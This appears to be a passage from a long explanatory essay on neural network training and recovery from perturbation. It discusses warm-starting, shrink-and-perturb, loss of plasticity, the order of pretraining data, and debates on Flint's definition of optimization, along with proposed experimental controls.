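| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The accuracies are low partly because the researchers did not alter the images at random during training and used a small, constant learning rate.

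Warm-started ResNets recovered completely in training loss, fitting the CIFAR-10 training images as well as fresh networks did, but they did worse on new images. Once the training loss is near zero, little is left to push the weights towards a solution that generalizes better. Warm-starting hardly affected logistic regression, as one would expect, because its loss is convex and both runs head for the same minimum.

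Even a few epochs on half of the data lowered the final accuracy. Ash and Adams then tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks matched the accuracy of freshly initialized ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little in common with their starting weights. These networks seem to have recovered by losing what they learned in the first stage, which removes the advantage of a warm start. Penalizing large weights improved both kinds of network but left a gap between them.

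Warm starts are still useful when the second dataset is small, which is why fine-tuning works. Ash and Adams trained a ResNet-18 on one dataset and then on varying amounts of another. The earlier training often helped when there was little new data, but training from a random initialization frequently did better when there was more.

### Shrinking the weights and adding noise

Ash and Adams found a remedy that takes one line of code. Before each new round of training, shrink-and-perturb changes every weight to

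θ ← λθ + p

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, and p is a small random number.

Shrinking the weights scales down the network's scores, which raises the loss but largely preserves its answers. The effect compounds across layers. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying the weights by λ = 0.6 multiplies the final scores by 0.6³, or 0.216. If "cat" led "dog" by 5 points, it now leads by 1.08, and the loss rises from 0.007 to 0.29.

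A warm-started network already fits the old images, so they produce tiny gradients and the new images dominate the total gradient. Shrinking the weights raises the loss on the old images, so they produce substantial gradients again and the network learns from both groups together.

In one test, a ResNet received CIFAR-10 images in batches of 1,000 and trained to convergence after each batch. With λ = 0.6 and a little noise, it was as accurate as a network restarted from random weights for each batch, and it trained much faster. Smaller values of λ could outperform the restarted network. Adding a lot of noise without shrinking made training take far longer and didn't fully match the restarted network's accuracy. Shrinking only the last layer did not solve the problem either.

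Shrink-and-perturb makes the network worse at first but improves its final performance, as deliberate resets do in reinforcement learning. Unlike a full reset, it keeps most of what the network has learned.

### Loss of plasticity

A network that learns many tasks in a row can slowly become worse at learning new ones. This is called loss of plasticity, and it differs from forgetting, which means getting worse at old tasks. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) measured it by giving a convolutional network thousands of small tasks of equal difficulty. In each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then had to tell apart two classes of ImageNet photographs, such as cats and houses.

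The network reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network (one with no hidden layers), and at some learning rates it did worse. The tasks had not become harder, so changes in the network must have caused the decline.

In a second experiment, an 18-layer ResNet started training on five classes of CIFAR-100 and received five more at a time, while still training on the old ones. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to do worse, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. Many of its neurons had become almost inactive.

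Dohare and colleagues prevented this with continual backpropagation, which replaces a few little-used neurons during ordinary training. It keeps a running score of how much each neuron contributes:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the neuron's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. From time to time the program picks the neuron with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new neuron has no effect until training changes those outgoing weights, so the program does not replace it for a while, to give it time to become useful. In a layer of 512 neurons, this replaced about one neuron every 200 steps.

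The ResNet lost no plasticity with continual backpropagation. On the two-class tasks, shrink-and-perturb and a penalty on large weights also preserved the ability to learn, apparently indefinitely. The standard tools Adam, dropout and normalization made the loss of plasticity worse.

### Undoing the damage with the learning rate

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, treat critical periods and the warm-start gap as one problem. They argue that the network stops making large changes to its internal features, so the early features stay in place. One reason is that weights tend to grow during training. In a network with normalization, doubling all the weights can leave the outputs unchanged, but the same step then moves the weights by a smaller proportion. For gradient descent, the effective learning rate is

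η / ‖θ‖²

so doubling the weights cuts it to a quarter. A schedule that lowers η reduces it further.

If this is right, raising the effective learning rate should let a network replace its early features. Lyle and colleagues trained convolutional networks for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10, then for another 70 on the full dataset. They kept the weights from growing and raised the learning rate again when the new data arrived. All three groups reached the same final accuracy without a reset. Leaving out either measure gave worse results.

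The same first stage of training leaves a lasting gap under one schedule and none under another, so whether the damage is permanent can depend on the schedule. The second stage was as long as the first, so the experiment does not show that a warm start saves time. It also did not include blurred images, which may be harder to recover from.

A long plateau in test accuracy can also make a temporary failure look permanent. Lyle and colleagues trained small transformers on addition modulo 117, using a fifth of all possible pairs. The networks fitted those pairs almost immediately but failed on the rest. At a low learning rate they could keep failing for several hundred thousand steps, yet they learned the general rule soon after the researchers raised the rate.

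High rates made some reinforcement learning agents unstable. Even when high rates worked, they had to be lowered again for the network to reach its best accuracy.

The learning rate is unlikely to explain everything. Prakash, He and colleagues found in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that when networks fail to learn a new task, the loss is already nearly flat in most directions at the start of that task, so gradient descent has little slope to follow. Inactive neurons, large weights and imbalanced gradients could each contribute, but the remedies overlap too much to separate their effects. Shrink-and-perturb, for example, reduces the weights, rebalances the gradients and adds variety at once.

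### Order of data in language model pretraining

Language model developers often train on general web text first and add more code, mathematics and other specialized material later. If early data had a lasting effect on the model, this order would matter.

In the first experiments of *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained small image classifiers of various sizes on random labels for 30,000 steps and then mostly on correct labels for 120,000. The smaller networks had largely forgotten the random labels by the end, but they were still clearly less accurate than networks of the same size that had correct labels from the start. In the larger networks, this difference nearly vanished. They may avoid the harm by using other neurons for the new task, since the most active neurons in the two stages generally overlapped less the larger the network was.

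They then trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. In the first half of training, each model was trained on either English or one of four alternatives: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, all models were trained on three parts English to one part of the alternative. At every size, the models that started with an alternative finished with a higher loss on English than those that started with English.

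This is less conclusive than it looks, because the order was not the only difference. The largest model trained on English for about 75,000 steps when it began with English and 32,000 when it did not. Harwani and Zheng say that training was largely long enough to converge, but this model read only about 1.4 billion bytes of text in total, little more than one byte per weight, so longer training might have closed the gap.

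Their remedy, Exposure Therapy, uses 30% of the steps throughout training for English text that the model would otherwise be trained on later. It reduced the English loss and the combined loss on both kinds of text. But it also raised the number of English steps to about 48,000, so this improvement can't be attributed to order alone either.

Early data can leave lasting benefits as well as lasting harm. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) moves a block of abstract, non-language training to different points in the run. The block improved later question answering most when it came before the language data, less when it came midway, and on average not at all when it came at the end.

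Introducing safety material earlier does not always make a model safer, however. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added rewritten text and examples of refusals to the training of a 1.7-billion-weight model. With ordinary text generation, the model was often safest when they introduced this material after 20% or 60% of pretraining, even though the model then saw less of it.

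Most studies of bad data mix it in throughout training, so they give little evidence about the effect of timing. They do suggest that language models, like the image classifier, tolerate meaningless data well. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), a mixture with 5% random noise raised the loss by only 0.2%. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that sufficiently large models could even benefit from added documents with their words shuffled. False but meaningful text can have a more lasting effect, although less of it remains in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that about 40% of the effect survived instruction tuning in a model with 65 million weights, and under 15% in one with 1.3 billion.

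### Plasticity of language models

Language models also lose plasticity, but slowly. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding weights on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each language before moving to the next. After every cycle, they copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight.

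For most models, the other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually the trend reversed in every model, later in the larger ones. The turning point followed roughly

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

where P is the number of weights and T the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion weights the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion after about 9 trillion. This fits the OLMo results of Springer and colleagues, where only the smaller model suffered from longer pretraining, but it extends the formula far beyond the sizes used to fit it.

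Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they read all eight languages mixed together, so switching languages was at most part of the cause. No single internal measure accounted for the decline. For example, in the model with 106 million weights, the average weight shrank for 12 cycles while learning got worse.

Weight decay helps here as well. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights and fine-tuned them on a range of tasks. Models pretrained with weight decay stronger than the usual 0.1 did better after fine-tuning. For a model with a billion weights and a long pretraining run, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best fine-tuned model.

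Restarting from random weights works well for image classifiers but is a poor remedy for lost plasticity in language models. *FIRE* (2026) tested it before a second stage of pretraining, and the restarted model did no better than the old one, which had already lost plasticity. Restarting probably discards too much useful knowledge.

A higher learning rate carries a similar risk, because it makes a network replace old features faster, whether or not the new data are better. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), further pretraining on low-quality social media posts damaged fully trained language models, and a higher learning rate made the damage worse.

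## Whether recovery is evidence of optimization or follows trivially from gradient descent

Networks that train too long on blurred images can stay less accurate even after many epochs on clear ones, so recovery is not guaranteed. When a run does recover, a sceptic can say that it was bound to, because gradient descent lowers the loss from wherever the weights are and a damaged network is just another starting point. Several readers of *The ground of optimization* raised similar objections.

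### Recovery that is true by definition

The reviewer who called Flint's clause about perturbations redundant was Vanessa Kosoy, whose critique won a prize in *2020 Review*, a retrospective on the online forum LessWrong. If F is one step of the system and T is the target set, a state s is in Flint's basin of attraction when

Fⁿ(s) ∈ T for every large enough n

where Fⁿ means n steps in a row. A perturbation that moves the system to another state in the basin can't stop it reaching T, because reaching T is the condition for being in the basin. No experiment could show otherwise. Kosoy added that dynamical systems theory already has a name for such a target, an attractor, so the definition is not especially new. Flint had acknowledged the connection.

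Kosoy's argument covers perturbations that eventually stop. If they continue, a system can stay in its basin forever and never reach its target. For example, if someone resets the estimate in Flint's square-root program to 1.0 after every ten steps, with a step size of 0.01, the estimate stays in the basin but gets no closer to √2 than 1.297.

The argument also assumes unlimited time, but a training run has a fixed length. Flint suggested that the definition could include a time limit. If someone overwrites the estimate with 2, the program needs about 115 more steps to stop. With a limit of 130 steps, it recovers if the change is made at step 10 but not if it is made at step 50. The basin then depends on the step as well as the estimate.

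### Metal bars and unused variables

Many systems that nobody would call optimizers also settle into a small set of states. Vivek Hebbar gave the example of a metal bar, in which heat flows until the temperature is uniform. This happens from any initial temperature distribution, provided the bar doesn't vaporize. The bar meets Flint's definition of optimization because uniform temperature is a small target with a very large basin of attraction.

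The bar can even recover in the loose sense, by becoming uniform again, without recovering in the strict sense of returning to its original temperature. If an insulated bar at 20 °C receives enough heat at one end to raise its average temperature by one degree, it settles at a uniform 21 °C. Similarly, a perturbed network can return to a low loss in a different region of weight space.

Robustness doesn't separate the bar from more interesting systems either. Hebbar pointed out that the bar still conducts heat after losing a tiny piece, whereas removing a tiny piece of an AI system's computer could disable the system completely.

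Another reader proposed a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. If the variable has 8 bits, 256 starting states lead to a single target state. If it has 64 bits, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ starting states do. The 64-bit version does the same thing as the 8-bit version, but it counts as vastly more powerful if power is measured by the size of the basin relative to the target.

The same reader noted that anyone can enlarge any system's basin as much as they like by adding such dummy variables. Training programs already contain some. ResNet-20's gradient has 274,000 numbers, one for each weight, and the program recomputes them at every step, so overwriting them just after an update has no effect. If we counted every number that someone can safely overwrite, training would therefore look about twice as robust, but we would learn nothing about the weights.

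### A damaged network as a new starting point

The objection is most direct for recovery in loss. Suppose that the curvature of the loss is never above β in any direction. One step of gradient descent on the full training set then satisfies

L(θ − η∇L) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L‖²

If the learning rate η is below 2/β, the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero. With β = 10, η = 0.1 and a gradient of length 2, it falls by at least 0.2 in one step. This holds for any weights, whether they came from training, an engineer's changes or a hardware fault.

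This doesn't guarantee recovery. The loss may stop falling at a flat point where it is still high, as it does when someone sets Flint's estimate to 0. The curvature may also have no upper limit, which is why the same program diverges when it starts at 8. But ResNet-20 reliably reaches about 91.7% accuracy from random weights. If damage reduces its accuracy to 50% and further training restores it, the result mainly shows that training works from one more starting point, probably an easier one than random weights.

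### Results that could have been different

Kosoy's argument guarantees that training recovers from perturbations inside its basin, but doesn't determine which perturbations those are. For Flint's function, algebra shows that the basin ends near ±7.21. For a network, researchers have to find out by experiment, and the results could have been different. ResNet-20 became stable to data order around step 2,000, but it could have stayed sensitive until its learning rate fell at step 32,000. The definition also doesn't imply that blurred images would do lasting harm and upside-down ones almost none.

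Flint answered examples like the metal bar by treating optimization as a matter of degree. Adding a robot that tries to get the ball in the valley to the bottom makes the system tolerate more perturbations, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. When a reader asked about a black hole that swallows the galaxy around it, Flint agreed that it qualifies but compared it to the ball, because it doesn't respond meaningfully to obstacles. *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, also accepts attractors as optimizers and adds that agents are the more interesting class.

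If optimization comes in degrees, it needs a measure. Flint suggested measuring how much smaller the target set is than the basin. This correctly gives zero to a rock sitting in a box, because its target and basin are the same. But it gives a high score to the program that sets a large variable to zero.

Defining the target as a particular function, so that the network must give certain outputs, fixes part of this problem. A dummy variable with 1,000 possible values then makes the basin 1,000 times larger, but it also makes the target 1,000 times larger because every value is compatible with the right outputs. The ratio of their sizes changes only if the target specifies the dummy variable's value.

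It also matters when researchers choose the target. A speaker in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* points out that one can interpret any behaviour as optimizing very hard for exactly that behaviour, and proposes accepting only simple goals. In a training experiment, researchers can write down the target before the perturbation so that they can't redefine success to fit wherever the run ends. The target could be, for instance, a loss barrier below 2% between the perturbed run and its undisturbed twin.

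The metal bar still meets Flint's definition, because its target is small, simple and obvious in advance. Settling down is therefore enough to satisfy the definition, so the useful question about training is what else its recovery involves.

### Ranking states instead of dividing them

Kosoy also objected that a target set divides states into good and bad, when it is more natural to give each state a score. Other readers agreed, and one gave the example of someone whose goal is to travel as fast as possible. This person has no final state to reach, because at any speed they still aim to go faster.

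Flint worried that a ranking would make the definition even easier to satisfy. For almost any system, one can invent a ranking that the system climbs, for example by ranking its states in the order in which it visits them. Flint found it "quite dicey" to solve this by allowing only rankings with a short description, and wanted to keep the focus on systems that recover from perturbations. He later became more open to rankings, provided that someone could find a measure of how tightly they constrain the system.

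Training avoids much of this difficulty because the programmer fixes a ranking, the loss, before the run. A ranking also handles partial recovery better than a strict target set. If a perturbed ResNet-20 ends at 91.6% accuracy and the target is 91.7%, a strict target set counts this as a failure, while a ranking shows that the run almost recovered. But networks with equal loss rank the same even if they are in different regions, so a ranking by loss can describe only recovery in loss, which is the least surprising kind.

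### Stray cells in the Game of Life

Krakovna and Kumar found another trivial case when they applied Flint's ideas to the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on their neighbours. They treat a perturbation as part of the starting board, so recovering from a perturbation is the same as succeeding from a different starting board.

An isolated live cell dies at the next step, so a board with a few scattered cells soon becomes empty. For this reason, they first counted the empty board as an optimizing system. They revised their post after realizing that any finite pattern tolerates some stray cells in the same way, so every such pattern would qualify, which made the category uninteresting.

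A reader suggested keeping these cases but separating them. If a stray cell dies before it can affect a distant pattern, the cell and the pattern are two independent systems, and the cell's death is no evidence about the pattern.

Some weights don't affect a network's output, such as the weight on a pixel that is always blank. If weight decay undoes a change to such a weight, the recovery doesn't depend on anything the network has learned.

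### Staying in a region and returning to it

The informative tests are those that a run would probably fail if the trivial explanation were correct. Suppose one hypothesis is that training returns a perturbed network to its old region, and the other is that training finds any good region. If accuracy would recover with a probability of 0.99 under the first and 0.97 under the second, seeing it recover multiplies the odds in favour of the first by only 1.02. If a low loss barrier has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01, seeing one multiplies the odds by 95. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

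Before looking for recovery, researchers should check that the perturbation moved the network out of the target set. If the target is high accuracy, resetting one ambient layer usually leaves the network inside that set.

When the perturbation is tiny, this check tests whether training amplifies a small difference. Just after the perturbation, the two copies are almost identical and have no barrier between them. If there is still no barrier at the end of training, the perturbed network has probably stayed in the region throughout. If there is one, training separated the copies. Neither result shows that training would reverse a large difference.

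The later pruning rounds that Paul and colleagues studied provide better evidence of a return, because pruning had first moved the network out of its region. Retraining could have lowered the loss without bringing the network back to that region.

### Recovery time compared with two controls

If a damaged network recovers no faster than a new network learns, it may have retained nothing from its training before the damage. The first control is therefore a network newly initialized with random weights and trained on the same data with the same learning-rate schedule.

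A lightly damaged network can easily reach a low loss faster than a new network, because it starts with a much lower loss. A stricter control is the undisturbed run, restarted from the checkpoint where it had the same loss as the damaged network. If damage raises the loss from 0.3 to 1.0, and the undisturbed run needs 2,000 steps to go from 1.0 to 0.3, the damaged network has to return to 0.3 in fewer than 2,000 steps to beat this control.

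| Steps the damaged network needs | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| 200 | the weights kept useful information that the loss doesn't show |
| 2,000 | the damage was equivalent to losing some progress |
| 5,000 | the damage made the network harder to train |

Both runs need the same learning rate. Otherwise, a checkpoint from the fast early part of training would appear to recover more quickly just because its steps are larger.

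Lee and colleagues' experiment comes close to this control because its two students had nearly the same outputs before they trained on Korean. The inequality for gradient descent applies equally to both, so it can't explain why the formerly bilingual student learned faster.

### Weight decay without a task

Weight decay can also bring two runs of the same network closer together, independently of the task, because it shrinks the difference between their weights along with the weights themselves. A control run can isolate this effect by keeping the weight decay but setting the task gradient to zero.

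The standard ResNet-20 run uses a weight decay of λ = 10⁻⁴ and a momentum of 0.9. Momentum means that each update also includes 0.9 times the previous one. Without a task gradient, one step is

v ← 0.9v + λθ
θ ← θ − ηv

After a few dozen steps, v settles near λθ(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which is 10λθ. Each step then multiplies the weights by about 1 − 10ηλ. Both copies and the difference between them shrink by this factor.

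| Learning rate | Steps | Shrinkage per step | Difference left after these steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32,000 | 0.01% | 4.1% |
| 0.01 | 16,000 | 0.001% | 85.2% |
| 0.001 | 15,000 | 0.0001% | 98.5% |

Multiplying the last column gives the total for the whole run:

exp(−3.2 − 0.16 − 0.015) = exp(−3.375) ≈ 0.034

A perturbation at the start would therefore shrink to about 3.4% of its size even if the network never learned anything from an image. The calculation assumes that v has settled and that the weights hardly change during the ten or so steps over which momentum averages. Using the exact update instead changes the result by less than 1% of its value. Without momentum, 71% of the perturbation would remain.

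Almost all of the shrinkage happens at the highest learning rate. A perturbation at step 2,000 would shrink to 4.2% of its original size, while one at step 32,000 would shrink only to 84%. A shrinking distance between two sets of weights is therefore weak evidence of recovery, especially after an early perturbation. Dividing the distance by the size of the weights removes the effect in this control, because the distance and the weights shrink together.

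In real training, the task gradient usually outweighs weight decay, and copies of ResNet-20 can end far apart even without a loss barrier between them. When the distance between copies grows despite weight decay, the task gradient or SGD noise must be causing the growth.

Weight decay can also create the kind of incidental target that Hebbar predicted for neural networks, where some simple quantity such as the average size of the weights settles at a fixed value. If normalization follows a layer, scaling the layer's weights doesn't change its output. The gradient is then at right angles to the weights and has length G/w, where w is the length of the list of weights and G depends on the data. Ignoring momentum, one step changes the squared length to about

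(1 − 2ηλ)w² + η²G²/w²

Weight decay reduces the weights' length and the gradient increases it. The two balance when w⁴ = ηG²/(2λ). With η = 0.1, λ = 10⁻⁴ and a steady G of 1, this gives w ≈ 4.7. If someone doubles the weights, their length will drift back towards 4.7. The same would happen with meaningless labels, although G, and so the final length, might differ. This recovery in length is therefore no evidence that the network has regained what it learned.

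### Perturbing the engine and the labels

If training recovers from weight perturbations only because of gradient descent, damage to the optimizer should often be permanent, because gradient descent cannot correct its own code, learning rate or running averages.

The evidence broadly supports this, since later steps can't undo a raised step size in Flint's program or an infinite running average in AdamW. But training tolerates some changes to the training process, including a new data order and occasional errors in the gradient. Each step changes the weights only slightly, so later steps can often make up for a few bad ones.

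Large training runs recover from some engine faults when software recomputes a suspicious step or engineers replace a faulty chip. This recovery comes from the monitoring software and the engineers, not from gradient descent. Together with the training program, they form a larger system that is more robust than the program alone. Whether "training" recovers from such faults therefore depends on whether the term refers to that larger system or only to the program.

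Changing the labels tests whether the task determines where training ends up. Suppose someone swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" partway through a ResNet-20 run and leaves them swapped. If training follows the labels, accuracy on the new labels should return to about 91.7%. Accuracy on the old labels should fall to about 73% if all ten classes are equally difficult, because the network would get nearly all the cats and dogs wrong. If a measure of recovery is the same whether the labels are correct, swapped or random, it probably reflects something other than the task.

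This test separates training from the metal bar, which has no labels to change. It doesn't exclude every trivial program. A program that sets a variable to 0 also passes, because changing one character makes it set the variable to 7. But someone has to write the answer into that program, whereas training is given only examples and has to find weights that fit them.

That difference bears on Kosoy's main criticism, that Flint's definition leaves out learning. For Kosoy, an agent can steer many possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, and a definition without this element puts the spread of bacteria in the same class as AI. A training program adapts to whatever labels it receives, so it has some of what Kosoy found missing. But recovery after a small change to the weights is not evidence of this ability to learn from data.

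### The tests applied to each perturbation

For most of the perturbations, gradient descent would produce part of the recovery from any reasonable starting point, but other parts of the result could have been different. The last column gives a control that would help determine whether those parts are evidence of optimization.

| Perturbation | Expected from gradient descent | Could have been different | Useful further control |
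|---|---|---|---|
| New data order | similar final accuracy | the copies share a region only if they separate late enough | push one copy out of the region and see if it returns |
| Nudged weights | similar final accuracy | sensitivity falls very early in training | larger nudges that cause a barrier at once |
| Hardware errors | loss falls again after a rare fault | some faults leave little trace in the loss but last longer | stop the faults, continue training and measure the barrier |
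| Reset layers | further training lowers the loss | many layers barely matter when someone resets them alone | give an undamaged network the same extra training |
| Lost stages | a new stage can learn | a stage built from its neighbours recovers faster than a random one | stop the failures and see if the gap closes |
| Pruned weights | the remaining weights adjust | the network returns to the region of the previous round | train a network of the same shape from random weights |
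| Removed abilities | practice improves the ability | facts return that were not in the retraining data | a network that never had the ability |
| Poor early data | training loss falls again | accuracy on new images can stay lower | raise the learning rate when the good data arrive |

Some experiments included some of these controls. For example, Xu and colleagues compared pruned models with randomly initialized ones, and Deeb and Roger used a model that had never learned the invented birthdays.

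Failures to recover are often more informative than recoveries, because the trivial explanation, that recovery follows from gradient descent, doesn't predict them. The warm-started ResNets matched freshly initialized ones on the training images, which gradient descent directly optimizes, but not on new images. If a damaged network were just another starting point, they should have matched on both. The trivial explanation therefore accounts for training loss much better than for performance on new images.
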